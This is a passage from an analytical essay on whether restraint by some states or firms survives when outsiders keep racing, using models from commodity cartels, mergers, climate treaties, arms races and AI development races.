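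In April 1928, Stanley Baldwin announced that all restrictions would end on 1 November (Hansard, *Prime Minister's statement*). Leakage was one cause, but Amery also blamed smuggling, opposition in Ceylon's legislature and the growing use of reclaimed rubber. Nelson, however, thought that only about 15% of reclaimed rubber competed with new rubber. Restriction had some success for those who practised it, as the proportion of British rubber companies paying a dividend rose from 21% in 1922 to 95% in 1927.

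The scheme was not a treaty either, since one government had imposed it on its own colonies. No colony could simply leave to enjoy the high price outside, so the usual temptation to free-ride played little part. The scheme still became a burden to the group as a whole, which makes the case more telling in one respect. In 1934, after the Depression had pushed prices down again, the Netherlands joined a new agreement that covered at least nine tenths of world production.

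Mergers can create a similar trap. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in 1983 that firms can lose money by merging even though the merger raises the price. In a market of ten identical firms that each choose how much to sell, two merge and cut their combined output. The other eight expand and replace 89% of the cut, and the merged firm earns about 40% less than the two earned separately. A merger in this market pays only if at least nine of the ten firms take part. When the production cost per unit is constant and the price falls in a straight line as output rises, m outsiders replace m/(m + 1) of any cut, which is the leakage formula with r equal to 1.

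The loss from merging depends on all firms choosing output at the same time. If the merged firm could commit to its output first, it could always produce the two firms' old combined output and earn what they earned before.

### When outsiders follow

Heugues (2013) complains in *The global emission game* that writers on climate treaties have rarely questioned whether one country's restraint substitutes for another's. They usually assume that each extra tonne of pollution does more damage the more pollution there already is, which makes restraint a substitute and conveniently gives the model a single equilibrium. If damage levels off instead, countries can respond to others' restraint with more of their own. For example, another discharge does little harm in a lake that is already dead, but a good deal in one that the neighbours have just cleaned up.

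Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, find another route to complements. In their model a state can cut emissions, which helps everyone, or adapt by building dykes and installing air conditioning, which helps only itself. When other states cut more, two things happen. A further cut is worth less to this state, because there is less climate change left to prevent. But the state also spends less on adaptation, and with fewer dykes it has more to gain from a further cut. If the second effect is larger, it follows the others' cuts with its own. With quadratic costs and benefits, this happens when

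f²/d > g.

Here g is the rate at which the benefit of further cuts falls as total cuts rise, f is how much a unit of adaptation reduces that benefit, and d is the rate at which the cost of adaptation rises.

In their examples, complements allow a treaty of at least three states, and sometimes of all states. Outsiders no longer undo what signatories do, and a signatory that leaves can lead every state to cut its effort. Large treaties are rare, though. In one set of simulations with ten states, all with complements, 2,616 of 2,620 runs produced the familiar treaty of three and four produced a treaty of ten.

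In the quadratic model of Finus and colleagues, when there are at least seven states and their choices are complements, the stable treaty has either three members or all of them. Full membership requires reactions close to the steepest that the model permits. In one example with 100 states, f²/d − g had to stay below 5. At 4.49 only three states signed, and all 100 signed only when it was almost exactly 5. At that point, states relied so heavily on adaptation that full cooperation raised total welfare by only about 0.01%. In the base case, full cooperation would have raised welfare by 176%, but only three states signed, and their treaty raised it by 0.2%.

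The same article proves who gains when signatories move first. If restraint is a substitute, signatories gain at the outsiders' expense, as in Barrett's large treaties, and a treaty of any given size achieves less. With 100 states and costly restraint, three signed and the possible gain was 136%. When restraint cost little enough for 46 to sign, the possible gain was 0.01%. If restraint is a complement, signatories that move first do more because they know outsiders will follow. Everyone gains, but outsiders gain most because signatories bear more of the extra cost. In the quadratic model with complements, moving first never enlarges the treaty and sometimes shrinks it from all states to three.

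Finus and colleagues consider complements possible between countries if adaptation and emission cuts affect each other strongly enough, but they found no estimates of the slope. Some statistical studies find that environmental standards in different countries rise together because of political pressure, cheaper clean technology and trade. Not all of these studies concern the climate, and none includes adaptation.

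Finus and colleagues are more sceptical about another kind of complement, in which cutting emissions makes adaptation more worthwhile within the same country. Large treaties would then bring large gains, but Finus and colleagues found only one study reporting this relationship, on flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and the Ganges. Furini and Bosello (2020), in *Accounting for adaptation and its effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, think the relationship is more plausible, since dykes and hospitals work better when disasters are fewer and smaller. But it also makes other countries' cuts doubly useful to a free-rider, and in their model outsiders are less likely to follow signatories in cutting emissions.

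### Would a follower slow down too?

For AI, we can only guess whether C would speed up or slow down if A and B paused. If C was racing mainly because it feared them, it may ease off. It would also have fewer of their advances to copy. But if C wants the commercial and military benefits for itself, it may speed up, because a pause puts the lead within reach and makes engineers and customers easier to attract.

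The standard economic model of a contest suggests that the same follower could do more or less in response to a leader's slowdown, depending on how far the leader slows down. Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth 100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined effort. If the leader's effort is x, the follower's best response is 10√x − x.

| Leader's effort | Follower's best response | Leader's chance of winning |
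|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 36 | 24 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |

As the leader slows from 64 to 25, the follower speeds up, because extra effort is now more likely to win the race. If the leader slows further, the follower reduces its effort, because a modest effort is enough to win. A moderate slowdown by the leader can therefore cause leakage, but a deep one does not.

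The model is crude because it gives the leader no head start and ignores the time a reaction takes. A follower that is years behind might not think it could win the prize even if the leader stopped altogether. When Britain gave up its rubber scheme, the trees that Dutch growers had planted since 1922 were only beginning to add to the supply. A state that decides to build data centres also has to wait for them to be finished.

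Even if C slowed down, A and B might not be reassured. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, combined effort falls from 80 to 10. Leakage over that range is negative because the follower ends up doing less than it did at the start, but the leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 10%.

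## Rivalry: when an outsider's gain is a signatory's loss

The public-goods models leave out the loss to a leader whose chance of winning falls from 80% to 10%. When relative position matters, an outsider that keeps racing can hurt the signatories even if it cancels none of the benefit of their restraint.

### The security dilemma

The outsider may mean no harm. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, which is called the security dilemma. Inside a country, by contrast, Jervis notes that people can put bars on their windows and alarm only burglars. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would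 let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right, because Germany did intend to use its fleet against Britain, but German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

C may likewise be racing only because it fears A and B, but that is little comfort to them.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is driven most by the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. The strength of this fear depends on how vulnerable a state is. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore minor wars on the Continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor once the aggressor's aims became clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it wanted to intervene early. Two signatories of one treaty can differ in the same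 way, and the more exposed one will probably lose patience with an outsider first. Jervis adds that governments act on the vulnerability they feel, which may not match their actual vulnerability.

In his view, cooperation is easiest when a state suffers little from being exploited but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down. Strength alone does not create these conditions. If a state is so strong that a breakdown would hardly hurt it, the others have no way to influence its behaviour, so they arm themselves.

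A state that is ahead may find it hard to reassure the rest. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to foreigners what the chips had been doing. With these chips, a leading state might promise not to develop anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think this promise would be extremely hard to verify, because unforeseen technologies could also threaten a deterrent, and checking for those would mean monitoring the state's entire research effort. The states behind would also be far weaker by the time such a technology appeared, so they might use their military and economic leverage early to demand that nobody pull far ahead.

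### Do states care about being ahead?

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions can help states cooperate without a world government. Many of them assumed that states care only about their own returns, or absolute gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood the rival realist school and so underestimated how much the lack of a world government discourages cooperation. Realists hold that states care largely about relative gains, or how much they get compared with others.

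In the trust game, each side gets 2 from mutual restraint, while a side that races alone gets 1 and leaves the other with −1. Suppose each side subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. If the fraction is a quarter, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 and racing alone 1.25, so restraint is still the best response to restraint. If it is a half, mutual restraint is worth 1 and racing alone 1.5, so racing is the better response. The trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the fraction exceeds one third. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and help to justify treating their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. But he finds that they matter much less if the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

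Having more states can make cooperation easier. Suppose a trade deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5, and each state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. If there are only two states, the first gets 3 − 5 = −2 and refuses. If there are ten, it gets 3 − 5/9, or about 2.4, and accepts, because it falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the eight that gain nothing.

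Restraint has the opposite effect. Two states that agree to hold back stay level with each other but fall behind the other eight. Snidal's result is therefore reassuring about deals that strengthen their members, but much less so about a partial treaty that requires its signatories to give up an advantage.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers attributed it to states' preferences. A government with no wish to outrank anyone may still worry about what a rival could do with a lead. If so, a new technology that makes a lead more useful in war would be enough to intensify rivalry, even if every government's aims stayed the same.

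### Three states in an arms race

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the best-known model of an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out its two equations. If x and y are the arms of two countries, and both countries have the same coefficients (Richardson let them differ), the equations are

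dx/dt = sy − fx + g

dy/dt = sx − fy + g.

The left-hand side is how fast a country's arms are growing. It rises with the other country's arms (the reaction, s) and falls with the country's own arms, because arming exhausts it (the fatigue, f). The constant g stands for grievances that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race settles if f is larger than s, but both countries arm without limit if f is smaller. With s = 1, f = 1.5 and g = 1, each country ends up with 2 units of arms.

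A third country makes it much harder for the race to settle. As Smith notes, every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. If A, B and C all react to one another, each has two rivals to match, and the race settles only if f is more than twice s. With f at 1.5, a race between any two would settle, but a race among all three never does.

Now suppose that A and B sign a treaty and stop reacting to each other. They still react to C, and C reacts to both of them:

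dA/dt = sC − fA + g

dB/dt = sC − fB + g

dC/dt = s(A + B) − fC + g.

This race settles if f² is larger than 2s², which means f must be more than about 1.41 times s. With f at 1.5, the treaty is just enough to settle the race, and A and B end up with 10 units each and C with 14. Without C, the same treaty would leave A and B with two thirds of a unit each, so C's presence multiplies their arms by fifteen even though both comply with the treaty. If f is only 1.3, the treaty fails to stop the race.

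When A sees B arming, it also can't easily tell whether B is arming against C or preparing to break the treaty. Smith points out that when two countries' arms grow together, the countries may be reacting to each other or both reacting to a third.

The equations are a weak basis for prediction. Richardson himself said that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith reports that most surveys find limited statistical evidence of stable reactions of the kind the equations describe. Britain did follow such a rule before the First World War, when it aimed for a fleet as large as the next two combined. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear. Some critics think that countries arm mainly for domestic reasons.

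States that do stop to think can still have trouble disarming. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms also help a state get its way in disputes, so both would gain by limiting them together. But if they cut too far, one of them would rather attack, a limit Fearon calls the war constraint. Arming to deter an attack also makes peace more expensive for the state that arms, so war becomes relatively more attractive to it, and the other state has reason to arm more as well. Fearon's model has no outsider. If A and B each had to deter C too, the lowest level of arms they could safely agree on would also depend on C, which isn't bound by their agreement.

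### Ten states that mind their position

An invented version of the ten-state pollution example shows how rivalry affects membership. As before, each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every state, and a state that practises q units loses q²/2. Now, for each pair of states, the more restrained one also loses r for every unit of difference in their restraint, and the other gains r.

An outsider gains 1 from each unit it adds but loses r against each of nine states, so it stops at 1 − 9r units and adds none once r reaches 1/9. As in the version without rivalry, there is no leakage.

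A group of k signatories values a further unit at k. When one of them adds it, that state loses position against its fellow signatories, but they gain exactly as much, so the group as a whole loses only against the 10 − k outsiders. Each signatory therefore practises

q = k − r(10 − k)

units, or none if this is negative. The signatories restrain themselves at all only if k > r(10 − k). Once outsiders do nothing, each signatory gets q²/2 and each outsider gets (1 + r)kq.

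At r = 0.5, three signatories would do nothing, because 3 is less than 3.5, but four would practise one unit each. At r = 1, five would do nothing and six would practise two units each. The table shows the stable treaty for several values of r, with gains measured against having no treaty.

| r | Signatories | Restraint by each | Gain to each signatory | Gain to each outsider | Total restraint | Total if one signatory leaves |
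|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 43.8 | 17.5 | 0 |

The main lesson from the last two columns is that rivalry makes a single departure more damaging. One departure from the treaty of three reduces total restraint by a quarter when there is no rivalry, but with rivalry, one departure from the stable treaty ends all restraint. This happens because the remaining signatories are too few for their joint benefit to outweigh what they would lose to the outsiders.

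A treaty can also fail without any signatory leaving or breaking a rule, and without any change in what the outsiders do. Suppose six states have signed at r = 1, and then the technology becomes more useful in war and r rises. At 1.25, each signatory practises one unit instead of two. At 1.5, it practises none, because 6 − 1.5 × 4 = 0. In the model, one of the outsiders would now gain by joining, since it currently gets nothing and a treaty of seven would give it 3.1. But the three that stayed out would get 43.8 each, so every outsider would rather another one joined.

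Without rivalry, an eleventh state that stays outside the treaty raises each signatory's payoff, but at r = 1 it cuts each signatory's gain from 2 to 0.5. A twelfth state that also stays out then ends the treaty.

Rivalry also helps the treaty in one way. A signatory that leaves the treaty of six gets 0, not the 24 that outsiders get, because its departure eliminates the benefits. It therefore loses 2 by leaving, whereas the third signatory in the treaty of three without rivalry was indifferent between staying and leaving. Rivalry makes every signatory indispensable, which gives each a reason to stay, and this is why the stable treaty grows as r rises.

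This protection works only if each signatory knows that it is indispensable and acts accordingly. A new government might leave because it misjudges the others or dislikes treaties. With rivalry, that departure would end the treaty rather than just set it back. The gain of 2 is also small, and inspections would wipe it out if their burden on each signatory were greater than that. And no country gains by being among the first five to sign, so the treaty may never begin.

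The example treats every pair of states as equally hostile, which is unrealistic. A state may not mind if an ally gets ahead, and four friendly outsiders would threaten it less than one hostile outsider. The loss may also grow faster than linearly. Still, abrupt changes also appear in other models of rivalry. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, studies states that repeatedly choose their arms, and finds that moving from an extreme advantage for defenders to an extreme advantage for attackers switches the game from one equilibrium to another.

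### A race that somebody can win

So far, the loss from falling behind has been recoverable. Some people expect the race for very advanced AI to end with a winner who can no longer be caught. That would weaken the threat of later retaliation, on which restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends.

In the game between A and B, mutual restraint gives each of them 1 a year, racing alone gives 2, and mutual racing gives 0. Suppose each state values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. Permanent restraint is then worth 10 to each. A does far better to stay than to break away, which would give it 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because B would race too.

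Suppose a year's head start may settle the race for good, and victory is worth 40, or 4 a year from then on. If A has a 10% chance of winning this way, breaking away is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 5.6, and A still stays. A leaves if its chance is above about 22%. If victory is worth 400, a chance of just over 2% is enough to make A leave. B is as willing to retaliate as before, but if A wins, there may be no later round in which B can do so.

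C makes this worse by shortening the time A and B can expect to benefit from restraint. Suppose C has a 10% chance of winning in each year of restraint, which would leave A and B with nothing. Restraint is then worth only about 5.3, and A will break away if its head start has more than a 9% chance of being decisive.

The same difficulty appears in models of war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos, reviewing earlier work, note that arming can prevent a war in the short run by giving a state leverage in negotiations. Peace is harder to keep over the long run if winning a war today gives the winner an advantage in any later conflict, and hardest if the winner can eliminate its rival.

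The usual reply is that progress is gradual and visible. If each advance adds only a little to a lead, a year's head start will seldom be decisive, and the other side will have time to respond. On this view, the chance in the example above is nearer 2% than 22%. A chance that low would save the treaty if victory is worth 40, but only barely if it is worth 400.

Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) supports part of this reply. It models two states that accumulate knowledge about AI until one makes a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither knows how much knowledge the breakthrough requires. Each new discovery has the same chance of being the last one needed, so the states never reach a round they know is the last, when punishment would no longer deter them. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

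Under some conditions the two states can make a deal. The follower stops its research, and whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on. This threat can enforce the deal even though the race has a decisive finish, because the shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to compete. Ordinary payments would work less well, since a leader that had pulled far enough ahead could simply stop paying.

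Whether a deal holds depends partly on how far apart the two states are. A follower close behind may prefer to keep racing, while a leader far ahead may see no need to share anything. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the gap were one discovery, the follower would break the deal, and if it were three, the leader would. A more valuable breakthrough can help the deal hold, because the leader then has more to lose if the follower overtakes it.

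Under this deal, unlike a pause, the leader keeps researching and, if the deal holds, reaches the breakthrough first. The paper shows that a decisive finish does not rule out enforcing a deal by threats, but it does not show that two states would both stop short of the finish while a third kept going.

Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that a rival would probably notice. Small-scale cheating might go unnoticed, but it would matter less. They suggest that the chance to cheat a little could even persuade some followers to accept a deal.

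### What the first to defect can gain

Aarne and Petrie turn these considerations into a single condition for two rival blocs that have already agreed to limit AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. If one bloc defects, the other notices sooner or later and defects too, and an unrestricted race begins. The winner gets U. The loser gets nothing, and so do both if the race ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability p. If the first bloc to defect wins with probability w when there is no catastrophe, neither will defect as long as

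U(1 − p)w < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a bloc would need about a 74% chance of victory to justify defecting. This threshold depends heavily on how much a bloc wants to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Their condition also implies that no head start could justify defecting if the chance of catastrophe, p, exceeds 1 − 1/U, where U is the value of winning, though they give this limit as 1/U. When winning is worth 1.5, the limit is therefore one third, not two thirds.

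They concede that the model makes defection look less tempting than it is, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the required chance of victory in the main example would fall from 74% to 68%.

For a given prize and a given risk of catastrophe, the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that an agreement that uses chips only to check what each bloc is doing can be more stable than one that builds the rules into the chips so that they block forbidden computations. If one bloc secretly found a way round built-in restrictions, it could race while its rival's chips were still locked. If the chips only monitored the blocs, both would still be able to break the rules, so the rival could respond as soon as it noticed the defection.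 This would keep the defector's chance of winning closer to 50%.

The drawback of that ease of response is that both blocs would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement failed. The built-in rules would also be the more stable option if a short burst of cheating could be decisive. Aarne and Petrie doubt that it could be, because with checks in almost real time, the defector would have perhaps only hours to complete its winning move.

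Jervis had described a similar effect in a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. He argued that the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, because those who left last would no longer fare so much worse than those who left first, so nobody would need to rush.

The two-bloc model leaves out C. Suppose that C's progress lowers the value of the agreement to A and B from 1 to 0.7. With a prize of 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a signatory would then gain by defecting if its chance of winning exceeded 52%, rather than 74%. Even with excellent monitoring, the first to defect would have roughly even odds against the other signatory, so the agreement would have almost no margin left. But a defector would also have to beat C. If A had a 60% chance against B alone, and C would win one race in five, A's chance of winning would be only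 48%, and A would do better to stay in the agreement.

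## Shared danger: when restraint pays even though a rival races

So far, A's main reason to race while C races has been that falling behind would hurt it. But racing may leave A worse off than falling behind would, because it can increase a danger that everyone shares. Suppose C's project alone has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that harms everyone, and a second project run by A would raise the total to 19%. Racing improves A's chance of finishing first, but it also raises the risk of disaster by nine percentage points. If the disaster is bad enough, A does better to hold back even though C races.

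This reasoning depends on the nine points. If disaster is just as likely whether or not A joins the race, the danger gives A no reason to hold back, however terrible the disaster would be. Much of the dispute about AI races depends on how much danger a state's own racing adds, although the people arguing seldom put it that way.

Formal models of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In their model, several teams each choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but the less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster. Teams take less care when they are closely matched, when they would hate to lose to one another and, less obviously, when they know more about one another's progress. A disaster is no worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy, which makes it hard for fear of disaster to outweigh fear of defeat.

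### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues drop that limit. In their model, a leader and a laggard compete to build superintelligence, and four quantities determine whether each races or pauses.

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser then gets 1 − W.
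- The cost of losing control, K, falls on both states. It is a multiple of the value of a safe win and can exceed 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, concerns what superintelligence requires and whether anyone can build it. When σ is small, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. Median forecasts of extinction are closer to 5%. Racing also makes a state faster, so racing while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

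For a leader that would win 90% of the time if both states behaved alike, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and K = 2, the formulas give these results.

| | Leader finishes first | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 90% | 15% | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 67% | 5% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 98% | 15% | 0.54 | −0.27 |
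| Both pause | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the laggard races, the leader does better by pausing. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of finishing first from 90% to 67%, but it also lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to 5%, because the leader would probably have been the one to cause it. The laggard races whatever the leader does. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%, which is worth the risk at this severity of disaster. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. It contradicts the premise that racing is always the best response to an outsider who races.

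Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both states behave alike. The leader pauses against a racing laggard if

K ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1,

and the laggard races against a paused leader if

K < (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1.

The model has four possible outcomes, depending on K and the gap. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they occur at the following values of K.

| Outcome | Two states that are level | A leader with a 90% chance |
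|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Each pauses only if the other does (Trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | – | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

At this level of uncertainty, subversion can occur only if the leader is far enough ahead to have more than about a 79% chance of winning. Two evenly matched states that fear disaster five times as much as they want to win are in a trust game, so if one is certain to race, the other races too.

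States pause more readily when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W is 0.7, the 90% leader pauses against a racing laggard once K passes 0.4 instead of 1.0. More uncertainty has a similar effect because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold at which evenly matched states pause whatever the other does falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

The model supports a leader developing more slowly, but not a moratorium that an outsider can outlast. A state that pauses in the model can still win, and in the example the paused leader finishes first two times out of three, so pausing resembles slow, careful development more than a halt. If the leader really stopped and the laggard kept going until it succeeded, the chance of disaster would be 15%, the same as if both had raced. The leader would have given up the prize without reducing the danger, so no value of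 K would make stopping worthwhile.

The 15% also sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. Varying the danger alone shows how much the result depends on that estimate. If a 90% leader thought that racing added the same speed at a 5% risk, it would pause against a racing laggard only if K exceeded 5.6.

### A danger that depends on the frontier

The second model includes time explicitly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two self-interested firms would do this without a government forcing them.

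Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and it becomes more likely the further the frontier is above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems that are already too capable stay dangerous until safety catches up.

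A firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns

e^(αx − βy),

so its own progress raises its profit at the rate α and the rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Danger depends only on the frontier, so the leader alone controls it, and a follower that races adds none until it overtakes. Fudenberg and Koh base a strategy they call pacing on this. The leader races to a distance above the threshold that it chooses for its own benefit, which may mean stopping at once, and then waits while the follower races to draw level. If they are still above the threshold at that point, both pause until safety reaches them, and from then on both advance at speed g. If safety has fallen so far behind that waiting would take too long, the leader races on instead.

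Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing danger. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α if it slows alone. If its rival slows too, it gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress hurts it less. These two amounts are the boundaries between three regions of effective hazard.

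Suppose, for example, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and cuts its rival's at a rate of 30% a year.

| Effective hazard per year | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race; lasting restraint by both is impossible |
| 5% to 20% | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 20% | Both keep pace with safety; constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium |

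The middle region resembles a trust game. Except at the region's lower edge, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races at once and 0.340 if it keeps to the threshold until the rival catches up, so it races, even though the difference is small.

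Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Time spent on the threshold is free of danger, and this outweighs losing part of the lead. The benefit ends once the rival overtakes, because the rival's racing then determines the danger and the former leader can no longer reduce it by holding back.

Fiercer rivalry would make joint restraint easier to sustain. If the rival's progress cut profits at a rate of 39% instead of 30%, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 0.5%, because the firms would gain almost nothing by racing side by side. The upper cutoff would stay at 20%, so fiercer rivalry would not make restraint easier against someone who refuses to stop. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If it ran at 90% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would be 1% and 4%.

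Hidden progress makes restraint harder. In a variant of the model, a new system stays secret for a fixed delay and only then earns profits and creates danger. A firm can race during this delay, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing at the same speed. In the middle region, joint pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Using the numbers above, with a constant hazard above the threshold and future profits discounted at 15% a year, the longest delay it can survive is about eight months at a hazard of 6%, 16 months at 7% and over three years at 10%. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal systems.

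An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reaches similar results under different assumptions. In that model, stopping is irreversible and ends any further danger, as it would if disaster struck only when some unknown threshold was crossed. If each firm learns about the other slowly enough, it gains nothing by stopping first, because its rival would not find out in time to respond, so racing until disaster strikes can sustain itself. The outcome also depends on how confident each firm is that its rival is rational. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when confidence is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high.

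### Reading one player as a treaty

All these models have two players, so applying them to a partial treaty means treating the signatories as one player and the outsider as the other. Roussel and colleagues think two players are enough for now, because few states have the computing power and talent needed, but they expect more players would make pausing harder. Fudenberg and Koh have firms in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

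Treating the signatories as one player assumes that they make decisions together and share whatever they win. It rules out one of them leaving, which is the possibility at issue. To see how much this matters, we can split the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model into two states, A and B. Each has half of the leader's 90% chance, and C has the remaining 10%. If one of the three finishes first, the others get nothing. As before, racing multiplies a state's weight in the contest by 4.5, and K is 2.

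With C racing throughout, A and B get the following payoffs.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.23, 0.23 | −0.10, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.10 | 0.08, 0.08 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the signatories acted as a single player, they would pause against C once K exceeded 1.0. As separate states, each stays in the treaty without further enforcement only if K exceeds 3.3. But C stops racing if K is above 3.7. So if all three agree about the danger, the treaty can hold against a racing outsider without further enforcement only when K is between 3.3 and 3.7. Below that range, A and B need some way to punish each other for leaving, just as they would if C didn't exist.

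The two-player reading also assumes that the signatories are ahead. If an outsider led, it would control the danger, and the signatories could lower it only by influencing the outsider. An outsider that is behind might also ignore the pacing strategy and keep going after it draws level. In the model, the follower stops there out of self-interest, because its own further progress would raise the danger, but an outsider that doesn't believe in the danger has no such reason to stop.

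### Which game are states in?

A race is easiest to model as a prisoner's dilemma if the model leaves out the shared danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security payoff equal to its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. This formula includes no reward for safety, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The paper's justification is that defeat is an immediate risk, while loss of control lies in the future. That may describe how governments think, but it assumes an answer to the question of whether restraint can pay while a rival races.

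Abraham and colleagues include the danger. In their RAND model the country that develops human-level AI first gets F and the other gets S. A cautious country has a chance x of finishing first against one that accelerates, where x is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and x is 25%, the left-hand side is 20. A harm above 20 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

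If its rival accelerates, a country is better off accelerating too, however large the harm c, because one racer is enough to cause all of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. With the same numbers, caution would be the better response to a racing rival if the second racer added more than 20 to the harm.

The August 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes the same assumption. It sets winning equal in size to losing, and supposes that the winner loses control of its system with probability q. If a state values winning at 1, losing at −1 and loss of control at −d, building alone is better than a joint pause only when q is below

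1/(1 + d).

Above that value, the game is a trust game. The crossover is 10% if loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to writers such as Hunter Ash, whom it quotes as arguing that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, a threshold that high would require loss of control to be no worse than winning is good.

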